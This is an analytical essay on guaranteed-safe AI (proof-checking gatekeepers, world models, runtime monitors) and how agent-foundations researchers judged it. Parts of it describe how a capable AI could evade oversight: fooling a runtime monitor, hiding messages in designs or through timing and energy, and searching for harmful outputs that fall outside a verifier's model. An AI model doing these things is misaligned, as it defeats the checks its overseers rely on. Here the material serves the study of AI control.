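# How agent-foundations researchers judged guaranteed-safe AI, 2023–2026

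## The two research programmes and the people who compared them

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for using powerful AI systems without first having to trust them. An AI system's output takes effect only after a proof shows that it meets a written safety requirement in a mathematical model of the world. Agent foundations is an older field, part mathematics and part philosophy, that studies what agents are, how they reason and when people can trust them. An agent is roughly anything that chooses its actions to bring about some result. Both programmes stem from the worry that AI systems more capable than people might act against human interests, and that tests beforehand might not reveal it. When the proposals for guaranteed-safe AI appeared in 2023 and 2024, several researchers who had worked on the theory of agents for years assessed them. Some thought the proofs would leave the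 central problem unsolved, while others saw a practical use for their own theory.

### From a proposed command to an action

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for any approach that gives an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee using three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* states mathematically which of those effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks whether an output, or the whole policy that generates the outputs, meets the specification in the world model, and it supplies evidence that other people can audit. Without a world model, a proof can only relate a program's inputs to its outputs, and cannot show whether those outputs cause harm in the world.

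In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) considered balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid as one application for an early demonstration. Suppose that demand is rising on a windless evening and an AI controller outputs a command to discharge a large battery now and start a gas plant in ten minutes. Where an ordinary control system would send the command straight to the equipment, Dalrymple's proposal adds a *gatekeeper*, which lets an output take effect only after it passes the verifier.

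The verifier first needs the world model to work out what the command could lead to. For a grid, the model contains equations for the lines, the generators and the battery. It assigns a probability to some unknowns, such as a transformer's failure rate. For others, nobody can defend a probability, so the model includes a range of possibilities, and the proof has to cover all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way. The model would list things people might do, and the specification would have to hold for each of them.

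Next comes the specification. Dalrymple's sample specification compares two runs of the model, one with the AI controller and one in which it does nothing, with every unknown resolved identically in both. It then sets a ceiling:

P(some person comes to harm with the controller, and would not have if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

That means the controller has a less than one in ten thousand chance of making somebody worse off in this sense. An AI system searches for a proof that the ceiling holds. Nobody needs to trust that system, because a separate, simple program checks the finished proof. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a checker would be a few hundred lines of code, short enough for people to verify. If the proof passes, the battery discharges and the plant starts.

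If the check fails, something else has to run the grid, since nobody can just switch a grid off. Dalrymple points to an existing scheme, the black-box simplex architecture. Before each command goes out, the verifier must establish that a backup controller could very probably still steer the grid into a safe state afterwards. The backup is useful only for keeping the grid safe. It takes over when the check fails or runs out of time, and the proof from the previous step has already shown that it can very probably recover. The safety argument is therefore inductive. Every step begins in a state from which recovery is very probable, and the gatekeeper allows only commands that preserve this.

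Checking each command as it comes is a variant in Dalrymple's thesis, however. His main design certifies the controller before deployment. Human experts and AI systems of roughly human ability write the world model and the specification together, and people audit every change. A training process then shapes a neural network until the search finds a proof about it, and only at that point does the network go to work on the grid. Dalrymple contrasts the result with ordinary testing. Testers estimate how often a model misbehaves on a finite set of questions. The proof would cover an infinite family I of starting conditions:

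for every C in I, P(the course of events from C is unsafe) ≤ p

Dalrymple and colleagues count both designs, and others, as guaranteed-safe AI. They grade world models from level 0 (none) to level 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. A black-box simulator learned from data is at level 1 of the world-model scale, and causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3. They think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. An objection that rules out an ambitious combination of levels may not rule out a modest one, so it matters which design a critic had in mind.

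### The founding documents

Three documents brought the idea to a wider public within nine months. On 6 September 2023, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research argued in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) that mathematical proof is the most powerful tool people have for controlling an artificial general intelligence, since no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. They wanted proofs throughout the physical infrastructure as well as around the AI system. In one of their scenarios, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory synthesise the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. If every machine involved required a proof of safety before it acted, the plot could fail at the design software, the chips that run it, the DNA synthesiser or the drones.

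Dalrymple's programme thesis followed in February 2024. He wrote it as a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of speculative research. ARIA backed the resulting programme with £59 million (*Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*). The forerunner of the thesis was *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft Dalrymple had posted by December 2022 under his online name, davidad. He has since marked the draft as largely outdated.

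*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared in May 2024, with seventeen authors. Tegmark, Dalrymple and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell discovered at the Bletchley summit on AI safety that their separate agendas were similar, and they name this discovery as a key cause of the paper. The paper therefore brings together at least seven earlier agendas under one name, including Dalrymple's and the one by Tegmark and Omohundro.

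The British programme has changed course since. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the position paper, now directs it; Dalrymple became technical advisor, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow "less likely" than it had looked in 2024. Frontier AI had also advanced faster than expected in the first version. ARIA therefore shifted £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools for formal modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. The programme ends in late 2027. A comment from 2023 or 2024 about "davidad's plan" thus concerns a more ambitious scheme than the one ARIA funds today.

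### What agent foundations studies

Much of the textbook theory of rational choice assumes that the decision-maker is separate from the world it acts on. A chess program fits this assumption well, because the board does not contain the program, the program can list every legal move, and no move changes its code. The study of *embedded agency* deals with decision-makers that are part of the world they reason about, such as a robot or an AI system on a server. Such a system is smaller than the world and cannot hold a complete model of it. Its actions can change the hardware it runs on, and somebody else may copy it, read its code or predict what it will do. How to define a good choice for such a system is an open mathematical question, because the usual definitions assume a decision-maker outside the world.

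*Reflection* is a system's reasoning about its own reasoning, or about that of a successor like itself. An AI system that designs its own replacement needs a reason to expect the replacement to act soundly. If the replacement is more capable, the older system cannot predict each of its decisions and has to rely on a general argument about how the replacement reasons. Mathematical logic limits what a formal system can prove about the soundness of its own proofs, and researchers in the field have spent years studying how much those limits matter.

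Another open question is what kind of thing an agent is. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, a bacterium swims towards sugar and a company pursues profit. It is far from clear which of these has goals in a sense that would help predict its behaviour in a new situation, or where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. The same uncertainty applies to large neural networks. If training has produced something inside a network that pursues an aim, a theory of agents ought to help researchers recognise it.

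Even agent-foundations researchers find their field's method hard to describe. Alex Altair (2025) titled a post *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*. It sets out the classical pictures of science, in which a theory must explain an observed phenomenon and earns credit by predicting new ones, and of mathematics, in which theorems follow from axioms that need not describe anything real. Agent foundations borrows from each. Its theorems are about idealised reasoners and are of little interest for safety unless real AI systems turn out to resemble those reasoners, so researchers in the field are betting that they will. A contributor to *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* defended this kind of bet by pointing to physics, which grew from a few unusually tractable cases such as the motion of the planets, and complained of a "predictability skepticism" among people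 who work on AI alignment.

Guaranteed-safe AI bases trust in an AI system on certifying its outputs, while agent foundations tries to base it on understanding the agent that produces them. Tegmark and Omohundro hold that people can check an AI system's proofs whatever the system is really aiming at. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how the core AI system is built, and claim that the guarantee stands even if nobody can interpret that system. On the grid, the verifier would pass the same command from a harmless controller and from one waiting for a chance to do harm, provided the consequences in the model were acceptable. For the engineer, this is the scheme's great merit, because nobody can yet determine what a system is really aiming at, and the scheme doesn't require anyone to. A researcher in agent foundations may still want to know which of the two controllers is in place, and what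 it would do where no verifier checks its commands.

Certifying a whole controller before deployment blurs the line somewhat, since the proof is then about the AI system itself. But the proof covers only what the network does within the world model. It does not identify a goal, and it does not hold where the world model is inaccurate. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that their approach resembles older proposals for "boxing" an AI system, which confine it by restricting its channels to the outside. They say the difference is that their gate lets through only outputs that have passed formal verification.

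### Whose opinions these are

Seven researchers made much of the agent-foundations contribution to the comparison. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the field began before the institute turned towards public advocacy. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski coined the term "embedded agency". Vanessa Kosoy created infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision under uncertainty, with a researcher who writes as Diffractor. John Wentworth studies natural abstractions, which are concepts that very different minds might all arrive at, and Altair works at the research group Dovetail.

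The two programmes overlap. Joar Skalse, joint lead author of the position paper, had earlier written with Garrabrant about AI systems that acquire their own goals during training, and the paper also cites work by Kosoy and Soares. Some supporters consider guaranteed-safe AI a continuation of agent foundations. But Dalrymple, Skalse and Ammann were defending their own programme, so their statements count as arguments for it or replies to critics, not as independent judgements from agent-foundations researchers.

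Two prominent critics came from outside agent foundations. Andrew Dickson wrote *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* in the year after the position paper appeared. Dalrymple and colleagues thank the other, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of the AI company Anthropic, for his feedback on the position paper. Doubts about the practice of formal verification do not depend on any theory of agents, so somebody could accept these criticisms and reject those of Yudkowsky or Wentworth, or the reverse. Readers easily confuse the two sets of objections because they appeared on the same websites and sometimes reach similar conclusions.

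The evidence for all these views is informal and comes from forum posts, the comments below them and a number of interviews. In early 2026, LessWrong's *Guaranteed Safe AI* page, an index on the forum where much of the discussion took place, listed thirteen posts with a total of 214 comments. Dickson's critique had drawn 60 of those comments, more than any other post. Of the seven researchers above, only Altair had written one of the thirteen posts, an essay on the nature of his own field. The index is incomplete, but it suggests that agent-foundations researchers mostly judged guaranteed-safe AI in passing, in replies to other people, so their remarks may be sincere but not carefully thought out.

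No known survey asks agent-foundations researchers what they think of guaranteed-safe AI. The nearest thing is *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a summary of seventeen loosely structured interviews, and its interviewer warns against reading it as a systematic survey of a representative sample. Interviewees who did not voice a view did not necessarily reject it, since the subject may never have come up. Most of the interviews took place one to four months before the write-up, and one took place a year before, so some interviewees may have changed their minds in the meantime.

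Comment threads have the same weakness more severely, because people choose which threads to join. Silence from Garrabrant or Demski on a given objection is not evidence that either accepts it. A person's choice of research also doesn't reveal which strategy they prefer. *My research agenda in agent foundations* acknowledges that one more person would do more good by slowing AI development than by working on agent foundations, but its author chose theory because that was their comparative advantage. Some objections that the field's results seem to support have no known author within the field. These are reconstructions, and they are only as strong as their reasoning.

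## What a proof about a model shows about the physical world

Much of the criticism of guaranteed-safe AI concerns the step from a mathematical model to the physical world. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- A proof establishes something about a mathematical model.
- Every model of a physical setting leaves something out.
- A capable AI system may act where the omission matters.
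- A proof of safety therefore does not bind what happens in the world.

People accept the first two points about bridges and still drive across them. AI adds a further problem, because a system behind a gatekeeper may search millions of candidate outputs for one that passes the verifier, whereas a river does not search for mistakes in an engineer's equations. If some of those outputs do harm only through something the model omits, the verifier will pass them too. Even without malicious intent, a system that looks for plans with few drawbacks will tend to find plans whose drawbacks fall outside the model, because the model does not count them.

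MIRI raised this worry before the proposals appeared, in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), which used an example from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages in his encryption system only if the attacker could factor a certain large number. Cryptographers call such systems "provably secure", a term that MIRI thought could mislead. Rabin's proof assumes that factoring is hard, and it offers no protection against somebody who steals the key.

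In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, Omohundro (2024) asked supporters and sceptics of guaranteed-safe AI which points they found unclear. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig answered the same day, 28 August 2024. He wrote that it is unclear what the guarantee actually guarantees, because one can only prove things about a formal model and all models are wrong to some extent.

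### Dickson's Mars lander

Andrew Dickson, a critic from outside agent foundations, had already developed the argument through engineering cases. His main example is the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked its design with a formal verification tool called PropCheck. PropCheck explored every state the design could reach, whereas ordinary simulation tests only some, so it could rule out design errors for every legal input.

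The guarantee extended only as far as the computer's design. It did not cover the descent through the Martian atmosphere, and a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have stopped the program. Dickson cites an analysis that attributed about 20% of the total risk of failure to software. Missions of this kind have failed about half the time, so on these figures roughly two in five would still fail with perfect software.

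Dickson concludes that nobody has a formal guarantee about the behaviour of any engineered system in the physical world, which is a little too strong. Researchers have formally verified part of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions, and the proof covers the motion of the aircraft as well as the code. But it assumes that the aircraft respond correctly to the advice and have no mechanical faults. Dickson could fairly answer that those assumptions cover most of what worries him.

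Dickson also asks how anybody would know that "this machine" is the one the proof describes. Suppose a laboratory buys a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it cannot make dangerous sequences. The laboratory can check every line of the proof and still not know whether the machine's circuits match those in the proof, or whether somebody added a back door at the factory. To find out, the laboratory would need the full design and would have to take the machine apart, and that much access creates its own security problems. The user of a chatbot on a distant server cannot inspect anything.

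Nora Ammann replied to Dickson and other critics in early 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). She argued that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system and show that nobody has changed it since, but accepted that this works only if people can also trust the hardware. Her answer reduces the problem, since a buyer would need to trust one secure component and its manufacturer instead of inspecting every circuit. But somebody still has to examine the hardware, because a digital signature cannot reveal a manufacturing defect.

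### Sound models and exact models

Ammann's main reply is that a model can be inexact and still support a guarantee. For example, "The temperature will stay below 50" may be true without giving the exact temperature. In terms she borrows from formal methods, a model is *sound* if everything that follows from it is true, and *complete* if everything true follows from it. She argues that for safety, the model has to be sound but not complete.

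The distinction is easy to put in terms of possible next states. Let R(s) be the set of states that can really follow state s, and let M(s) be the set that the model allows. The model is a *sound overapproximation* if

R(s) ⊆ M(s) for every state s in the range of use

The model then allows everything that can happen, and perhaps much that cannot. If every course of events in the model is safe, every real course of events is safe too, because each real one is also in the model. In an exact model, M(s) would equal R(s).

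For example, a tank of liquid might be at 40 degrees and have to stay at or below 50. Its temperature actually rises by at most 2 degrees per step, but the engineers who write the model don't know this. They have to choose r, the largest rise per step that the model allows. The verifier can then certify as many whole steps of r degrees as fit into the 10 degrees of headroom.

| Largest rise per step in the model | Steps the verifier can certify | Highest temperature the tank can really reach by then |
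|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 10 | 60 |
| 2 degrees | 5 | 50 |
| 3 degrees | 3 | 46 |
| 15 degrees | 0 | 40 |

A model that allows 3 degrees is inexact, but its guarantee is true. The engineers lose two steps that would have been safe, which may be acceptable. If they allow 15 degrees, the model is sound but useless, since the verifier cannot approve even one step. If they allow 1 degree, the verifier certifies ten steps, after which the tank may stand at 60. The proof behind that certificate is valid, but its conclusion about the tank is false because the model assumes too little heating.

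The engineers cannot prove that their figure is high enough, because R(s) describes a physical tank and theorems are proved from mathematical assumptions. They can take measurements, consult the physics and add a margin. If a thousand measurements never show a rise above 1.8 degrees, a figure of 3 looks safe, but it could still be too low if all the measurements were taken in winter. A wider margin protects against such surprises but lets the engineers certify fewer steps, so they have to weigh the risk of a false guarantee against the risk that it certifies too little to be useful.

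Guarantees in the form of probabilities have the same weakness. Dickson took supporters to be promising failure rates of zero, and Ammann objected that a proof can also establish an upper bound on a probability. But that bound holds only if the world stays within what the model allows. If p is the proved ceiling on harm in that case, and u is the probability that the world does something the model rules out, then

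P(harm) ≤ p + u

If p is one in ten thousand and u is one in a hundred, the total is a little over one in a hundred. A better proof would hardly change that total, and u cannot be calculated from the model itself.

Dickson and Ammann's most concrete disagreement about how much an overapproximation can safely ignore concerns a new virus. Dickson argued that to predict precisely whether a virus will harm people, scientists would have to simulate the virus and a whole human body over years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell of two billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data are equally out of reach. When scientists at Google mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, a millionth of the whole, the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even perfect physics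 would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that cannot be derived from physical laws alone.

Ammann replied that this much detail is needed only for precise predictions, such as how often a given patient will cough. She suggested that scientists could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. They would model the contact within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein can help the virus into a cell, the virus is harmless. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she accepts that drawback, as the engineers do with the 3-degree tank.

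Ammann's proposal replaces an impossible simulation with a much smaller one, though she says it is still too hard for current capabilities. It also assumes that a sequence does harm only by getting into cells in this way, which a biologist would want to examine. Dickson had already mentioned that somebody could instead insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with a gene-editing tool. Ammann's test as described would not detect that, so the guarantee would need a further model for it, and another for each route that biologists can think of.

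Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the other critic from outside agent foundations, thought the whole idea hopeless. In a comment on Ammann's post, he called it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. He also complained that advocates stress simple, closed domains when discussing feasibility but powerful AI in general when discussing importance. Ammann's own account of the scope partly supports him. She recommends the approach for domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or cases where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do.

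One of Ammann's examples also supports her argument less than it seems to. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, which the engineers approximated with three imaginary springs. The robot later won matches against human players. This is good evidence that a crude model can be useful, but not that anyone can show one to be sound, because, as Ammann notes, the springs come with no certified error bound.

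### Catching a bad model in use

Even if nobody can prove that a model is sound, engineers can watch for signs that it isn't. Ammann's second line of defence is a *runtime monitor*, which compares measurements with the model while the system is operating and hands control to a more conservative controller if they disagree. In the tank example, the model wrongly assumes that the temperature rises by at most 1 degree a step. After one step the thermometer reads 42, but the model allows at most 41. The monitor can then have the heater turned off with 8 degrees to spare, whereas under the proof alone it could have stayed on for nine more steps.

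Fresh measurements also let engineers recover some of the steps that a cautious model rules out. With the 3-degree model, the verifier certifies three steps from 40 degrees. If the tank then measures 46 degrees, the highest it can actually reach in three steps, a new proof can certify a fourth. The engineers then get four of the five steps that a perfect model would have allowed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for AI systems, which could run for a fixed period and then shut down or move to a safe mode unless a new proof succeeds. This partly answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees would hold only over short periods, because a short guarantee can be enough if the engineers can keep renewing it.

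But a monitor helps only if the error shows up early enough in something it measures. If the liquid in the tank begins to react at 45 degrees and heats up by 20 degrees in a single step, the first reading that contradicts the model comes only as the damage occurs. A thermometer will not detect a crack in the tank wall. The University of York adds, in its account of world models for autonomous systems, that when visibility falls or a sensor becomes less reliable, a self-driving vehicle has to detect the change and work out what it implies for safe operation.

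In the scheme that Dalrymple and Ammann favour, the verifier proves within the world model that the backup controller can bring the system back to safety. If the monitor then finds that the model is wrong, that proof is also in doubt. This hardly matters for the tank, because turning off a heater requires little theory, but it might matter a great deal for an electricity grid in a state that nobody modelled. The backup should therefore depend on as little of the main model as possible.

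Hatfield-Dodds thought runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Monitoring is still useful with Ammann's guarantee, which depends on the model being accurate, because the monitor checks for breaches of that condition. It would be pointless only if the guarantee were unconditional. His remark does count against the name "guaranteed-safe AI", because once safety also depends on sensors and a fallback, it rests partly on ordinary engineering evidence. Another commenter, who works on guaranteed-safe AI and regards it as one imperfect layer of defence among several, said that on this view the word "guaranteed" is a misnomer.

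A monitor is weakest against an AI system that knows about it, since such a system could choose outputs whose early effects match the model's predictions. Ammann proposes the approach only for AI systems that are too dangerous to deal with directly but are "not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles" by computation alone. She does not claim that the model would hold for more capable systems.

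### How capable the world model has to be

Some critics suspect that a model good enough to check a powerful AI system would have to be about as capable as the system itself. Two people debated this at length on LessWrong, in the discussion of the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. The sceptic thought it very unlikely that anybody could build an interpretable world model that predicts as well as the AI system, even with vast amounts of AI labour. The sceptic also thought caution would not help much, since most of the difficulty is in predicting the world at all.

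The sceptic gave the example of an AI system that writes code, some of which might exploit an undiscovered security flaw. If a world model rejects anything that might be an attack but can't distinguish attacks from harmless code, it will reject all code, just as the 15-degree tank model rejects every step. To distinguish them, the model probably needs to be nearly as intelligent as the system that wrote the code.

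The paper's defender replied that the model has to predict only the variables that matter to the safety specification, and only for outputs the AI system can produce. The sceptic objected that those variables can depend on almost anything else. Predicting only the lower-case text of scientific papers, the sceptic said, is just as hard as predicting text in general.

In reply, the defender gave examples of narrow proofs that people already rely on. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the earth's climate. Cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting the people who use it. A modest model might likewise be enough to prove that an AI system will never tamper with a certain sensor, or that it will never copy itself to an outside computer. More ambitious specifications would need a more detailed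 model, but not necessarily a complete one.

The sceptic accepted the examples but objected that existing tools can already check bridges and protocols. A world model would be useful only if it let people check something they cannot check today, and the sceptic thought it would have to be very capable to do that. A model with the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would be no use even if it were perfectly interpretable. The defender agreed that GPT-3's abilities are too shallow, but said that verification usually requires deep ability only in a narrow area. For example, a detailed model of the human body could show whether a chemical is safe to swallow. People could use it to check drugs proposed by an AI system, even if that system knew many things the model left out.

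The defender seems right that the world model need not match the AI system in every domain. How much it must cover depends largely on what the gatekeeper lets through. A command to a battery is a few numbers, and an engineer can list the ways they affect the grid. A computer program can do nearly anything a computer can do, so the sceptic's worry is much stronger for programs, unless the gatekeeper also requires a proof of what the program does. But nobody has yet built the detailed model of the body, and Dickson's figures about cells and brains suggest that even a "narrow" model may have to be very detailed. The exchange leaves open how many useful tasks lie between those that existing tools can check and those that need a model as capable as the AI system.

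A very capable model would also be hard to audit. Ammann wants people to be able to inspect the whole model, though she allows that small neural networks might represent parts of it. Skalse has written that developers of interpretable AI systems in general would probably have to accept some uninterpretable components to keep performance competitive in some domains. If the same is true of world models, people could not check those components for soundness by reading them and would have to test them instead.

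### A modeller inside the world

Dickson's obstacles are practical, and better instruments and faster computers would reduce them, though he expects little improvement in the near term. Agent foundations gives a reason to expect omissions in a world model however good the instruments become. In Garrabrant and Demski's account, an embedded agent is smaller than its environment, is made of the same kind of parts, and has no sharply defined input and output channels. The same is true of the people who write a world model and of the computer that checks proofs about it.

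Wentworth, Demski, Garrabrant and Yudkowsky are not known to have made this argument against guaranteed-safe AI. In its 2013 post, MIRI made a related point about proofs in general, but that was a decade before the proposals. The embedded-agency objection is therefore a reconstruction from the field's general ideas, and some parts of it are stronger than others.

The point about size is the weakest part of the objection. A model inside the world cannot contain every detail of the world, since it would have to contain itself as well, but a sound overapproximation doesn't need every detail. "Anything may happen" is a very short model, and it is sound. A small model has to leave a lot unspecified, so fewer actions can be certified, as in the tank example, but the guarantees it does give can still be true.

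The modeller is part of the world being modelled, which causes more trouble. A verifier for an electricity grid runs on electricity from that grid, so a command that cuts power to the wrong building could stop the verifier before its next check. Demand forecasts can change demand if people read them. Engineers can add such feedback loops to the model once they think of them, but soundness requires a reason to believe that they have thought of all the ones that matter.

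The guaranteed-safe scheme assumes that an AI system affects the world through its outputs, which the gatekeeper can check. But computers also affect the world through heat, electrical noise and timing. In the Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads the same memory cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip. Attackers have used this to extract cryptographic keys. In the digital model of the memory, reading a cell has no effect on its neighbours, so a proof in that model would wrongly rule out the attack.

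Ammann's defence against hidden messages shows how easily a way of sending information can be overlooked. An AI system might hide harmful information in an otherwise correct engineering design, so she proposes requiring a proof that the design is the *only* correct solution. The system could then only give that solution or refuse, which would convey at most one bit. A commenter noticed that it might also send information by varying how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. An operator can block both channels, for instance by releasing every answer at a fixed time, but only after somebody has noticed them.

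The most serious problem is that a model can omit variables its maker has never thought of. In Ammann's scheme, a modeller who does not know a variable's value can let it range widely, but only if they know the variable exists. A chemist writing a safety model for uranium salts in 1880 could have allowed wide ranges for toxicity and flammability, but would have left out radioactivity, which was not discovered until 1896. No margin on the other quantities would have protected people handling the salts from radiation.

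A partial remedy, which engineers often use, is to add a term for disturbances of unknown origin. The tank model, for example, could allow an extra degree per step from any cause. An unknown cause then doesn't undermine the proof if its effects show up in a listed variable and stay within the allowance. The remedy fails if the effects are larger, or if the harm is something the model doesn't represent, such as radiation damage in a model of toxicity and fire.

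Garrabrant and Demski discuss a closely related problem, which they call *realizability*. The standard guarantees for a Bayesian reasoner, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in, assume that the true environment is among its initial hypotheses. An agent smaller than its environment generally cannot meet that condition. A sound overapproximation only requires the truth to fall somewhere within a permitted range, so no single hypothesis has to be exactly right. Supporters hope to meet this weaker condition with sets of probability distributions. But the truth must actually fall within the range, and the ranges considered depend on the modeller's own concepts.

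The force of the objection depends on what supporters claim for their models. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) set out the beliefs behind ARIA's funding in this area, including that people will eventually build models that "comprehensively capture the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin human flourishing". Anyone who takes embedded agency seriously will find "comprehensively" very hard to defend. Ammann's 2025 version needs only a sound model of one well-understood setting at a time. The reconstructed objection shows why the modellers could be wrong about such a model's soundness without having made any mistake they could recognise, though it does not show that such a model is impossible for a battery on a grid.

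### Omohundro's reply: design things that people can model

Steve Omohundro replied in the discussion of Ammann's post that engineers mostly choose what to build, whereas the critics picture an engineer trying to describe the world as it is. He argued that engineers can choose things whose behaviour is easy to describe. Chip designers, for example, follow layout rules so that the finished circuit behaves like the digital model, which lets them reason about ones and zeros instead of electrons. Similarly, no method can decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop, but programmers can restrict themselves to programs for which they can prove the answer.

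He applied this to DNA synthesis. A biosafety board, he said, would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would refuse everything else. He said that he and Tegmark had never meant the machine to work out for itself whether a sequence is safe for people. Dickson's misreading is understandable, since their paper did speak of designs that are "provably safe for humans". With a list, the proof doesn't require simulating a body or even a cell membrane. It has to cover the device that compares a sequence with the list and the hardware that stops people from tampering with it. It doesn't cover whether the permitted sequences are harmless, which the board decides by ordinary scientific judgement.

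The same strategy would help with much of the embedded-agency objection. If a computer's timing might leak information, engineers can build one that always answers at fixed intervals. If a verifier depends on the grid it protects, they can give it a separate power supply. Each choice removes something the model would otherwise have to describe. But the model would still have to describe people and the weather, and engineers can remove only the dependencies they know about.

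Omohundro's favourite evidence is the world's millions of bridges, many of which have stood for centuries because their builders followed rules. A commenter on Dickson's post replied that those rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, but that someone who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still build in a fatal flaw. Omohundro largely agreed that today's engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries. He took this as a reason for more proof, since a proof can cover every action open to a specified class of attackers, while testers can only try some.

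Another exchange below Dickson's post concerned the container ship that lost power in 2024 and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. Omohundro saw the collapse as a failure of safety engineering that better design could have prevented. His critic asked at what level of detail anyone would prove that a ship will not lose power, since the problem is hopeless at the level of basic physics and trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail. Omohundro answered that engineers cannot prevent every physical failure but can bound the probability of failure and design the ship and the bridge to limit the damage. To do that, they would have to decide which failures and attackers to include in the model, and the proof would not cover any others.

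## Infra-Bayesian world models and the judgement of the theory's own researchers

Engineers deciding which failures a model should include often disagree about how likely each failure is, or about which scientific theory describes it best. Dalrymple's original plan handled these disagreements with *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory from agent foundations developed by Kosoy and Diffractor. It describes how an agent can learn and make decisions using sets of probability distributions, judging each option by the distribution in the set that is worst for it. Kosoy and the people who had studied with her could therefore assess this part of the plan as specialists.

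### Why the plan uses sets of distributions

A Bayesian reasoner has a realizability problem when the true environment is missing from its hypotheses, and it cannot avoid this by starting with every possible hypothesis. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to Kosoy's theory, cites the "no-free-lunch" theorems of learning theory, which imply that an agent cannot begin by treating all environments as equally likely, or even as possible. If every continuation of a sequence is equally likely, a thousand dry days are no evidence about the next day. To learn from experience, the agent has to favour some hypotheses, and the truth may be one it left out. Daniel Filan opened his 2021 interview with Kosoy on the podcast AXRP with this problem.

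A second reason is that some uncertainty has no agreed probability, even when everyone can name the possibilities. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), illustrated this with the Black-Scholes model of financial markets. An analyst can use the model for ordinary price movements while knowing that a crash it does not describe might happen. Nobody can say how likely such a crash is, but a careful analysis has to allow for it. Rival scientific theories present a similar difficulty, and with a set, modellers can include several theories without first agreeing on a probability for each.

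### The worst case over a set

Let C be a set of probability distributions over possible courses of events, and let U be a score for each course of events. Each distribution P in C gives an expected score, E_P[U]. The *worst-case expectation* is the lowest of these:

E_C[U] = min E_P[U], taken over all P in C

An agent that follows this rule picks the policy with the highest worst-case expectation. If C contains a single distribution, the rule reduces to maximizing ordinary expected value. Statisticians call a set like C a *credal set*.

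Suppose two teams of engineers model the same grid controller. One finds a 0.5% chance that it causes harm within a year and the other finds 3%, while the specification allows at most 2%. If a year without harm scores 1 and a year with harm scores 0, the expected scores are 0.995 and 0.97, and the specification requires at least 0.98. The controller passes if the two models are averaged with equal weight, which gives a 1.75% chance of harm, but fails if it is judged by the worst case, which is 3%.

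The average depends on how much weight each model gets. If the pessimistic model has weight w, the average chance of harm is 0.5% + 2.5% × w, which stays within the limit only if w is at most 0.6. Someone who gives that model a weight of 0.7 gets 2.25% and rejects the controller. Under the worst-case rule, the teams don't have to settle on w.

They do have to agree on which models belong in the set. If a third team adds a model with a 10% chance of harm, the controller fails by a wide margin, however far-fetched that model is. The rule can also favour a controller that looks worse on most of the evidence. A second controller with a 1.8% chance of harm in one model and 1.9% in the other passes the worst-case test, although under the optimistic model it is more than three times as dangerous as the first.

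In the plan that Kolly and Segerie describe, the world model takes a state and returns a set of distributions over possible next states. As with a sound overapproximation, the guarantee holds only if the set contains the true distribution. If the first controller's real chance of harm is 4%, the worst case of 3% is too low. Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that infra-Bayesianism helps with known possibilities that lack a probability, but not with possibilities nobody has considered.

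### What the theory adds to a set of probabilities

The entry *infra-Bayesianism* in nLab, an online mathematics reference, describes the theory as an account of learning through action that generalises the older idea of credal sets. One reason to go beyond a plain credal set is that worst-case reasoning can go wrong when new evidence arrives.

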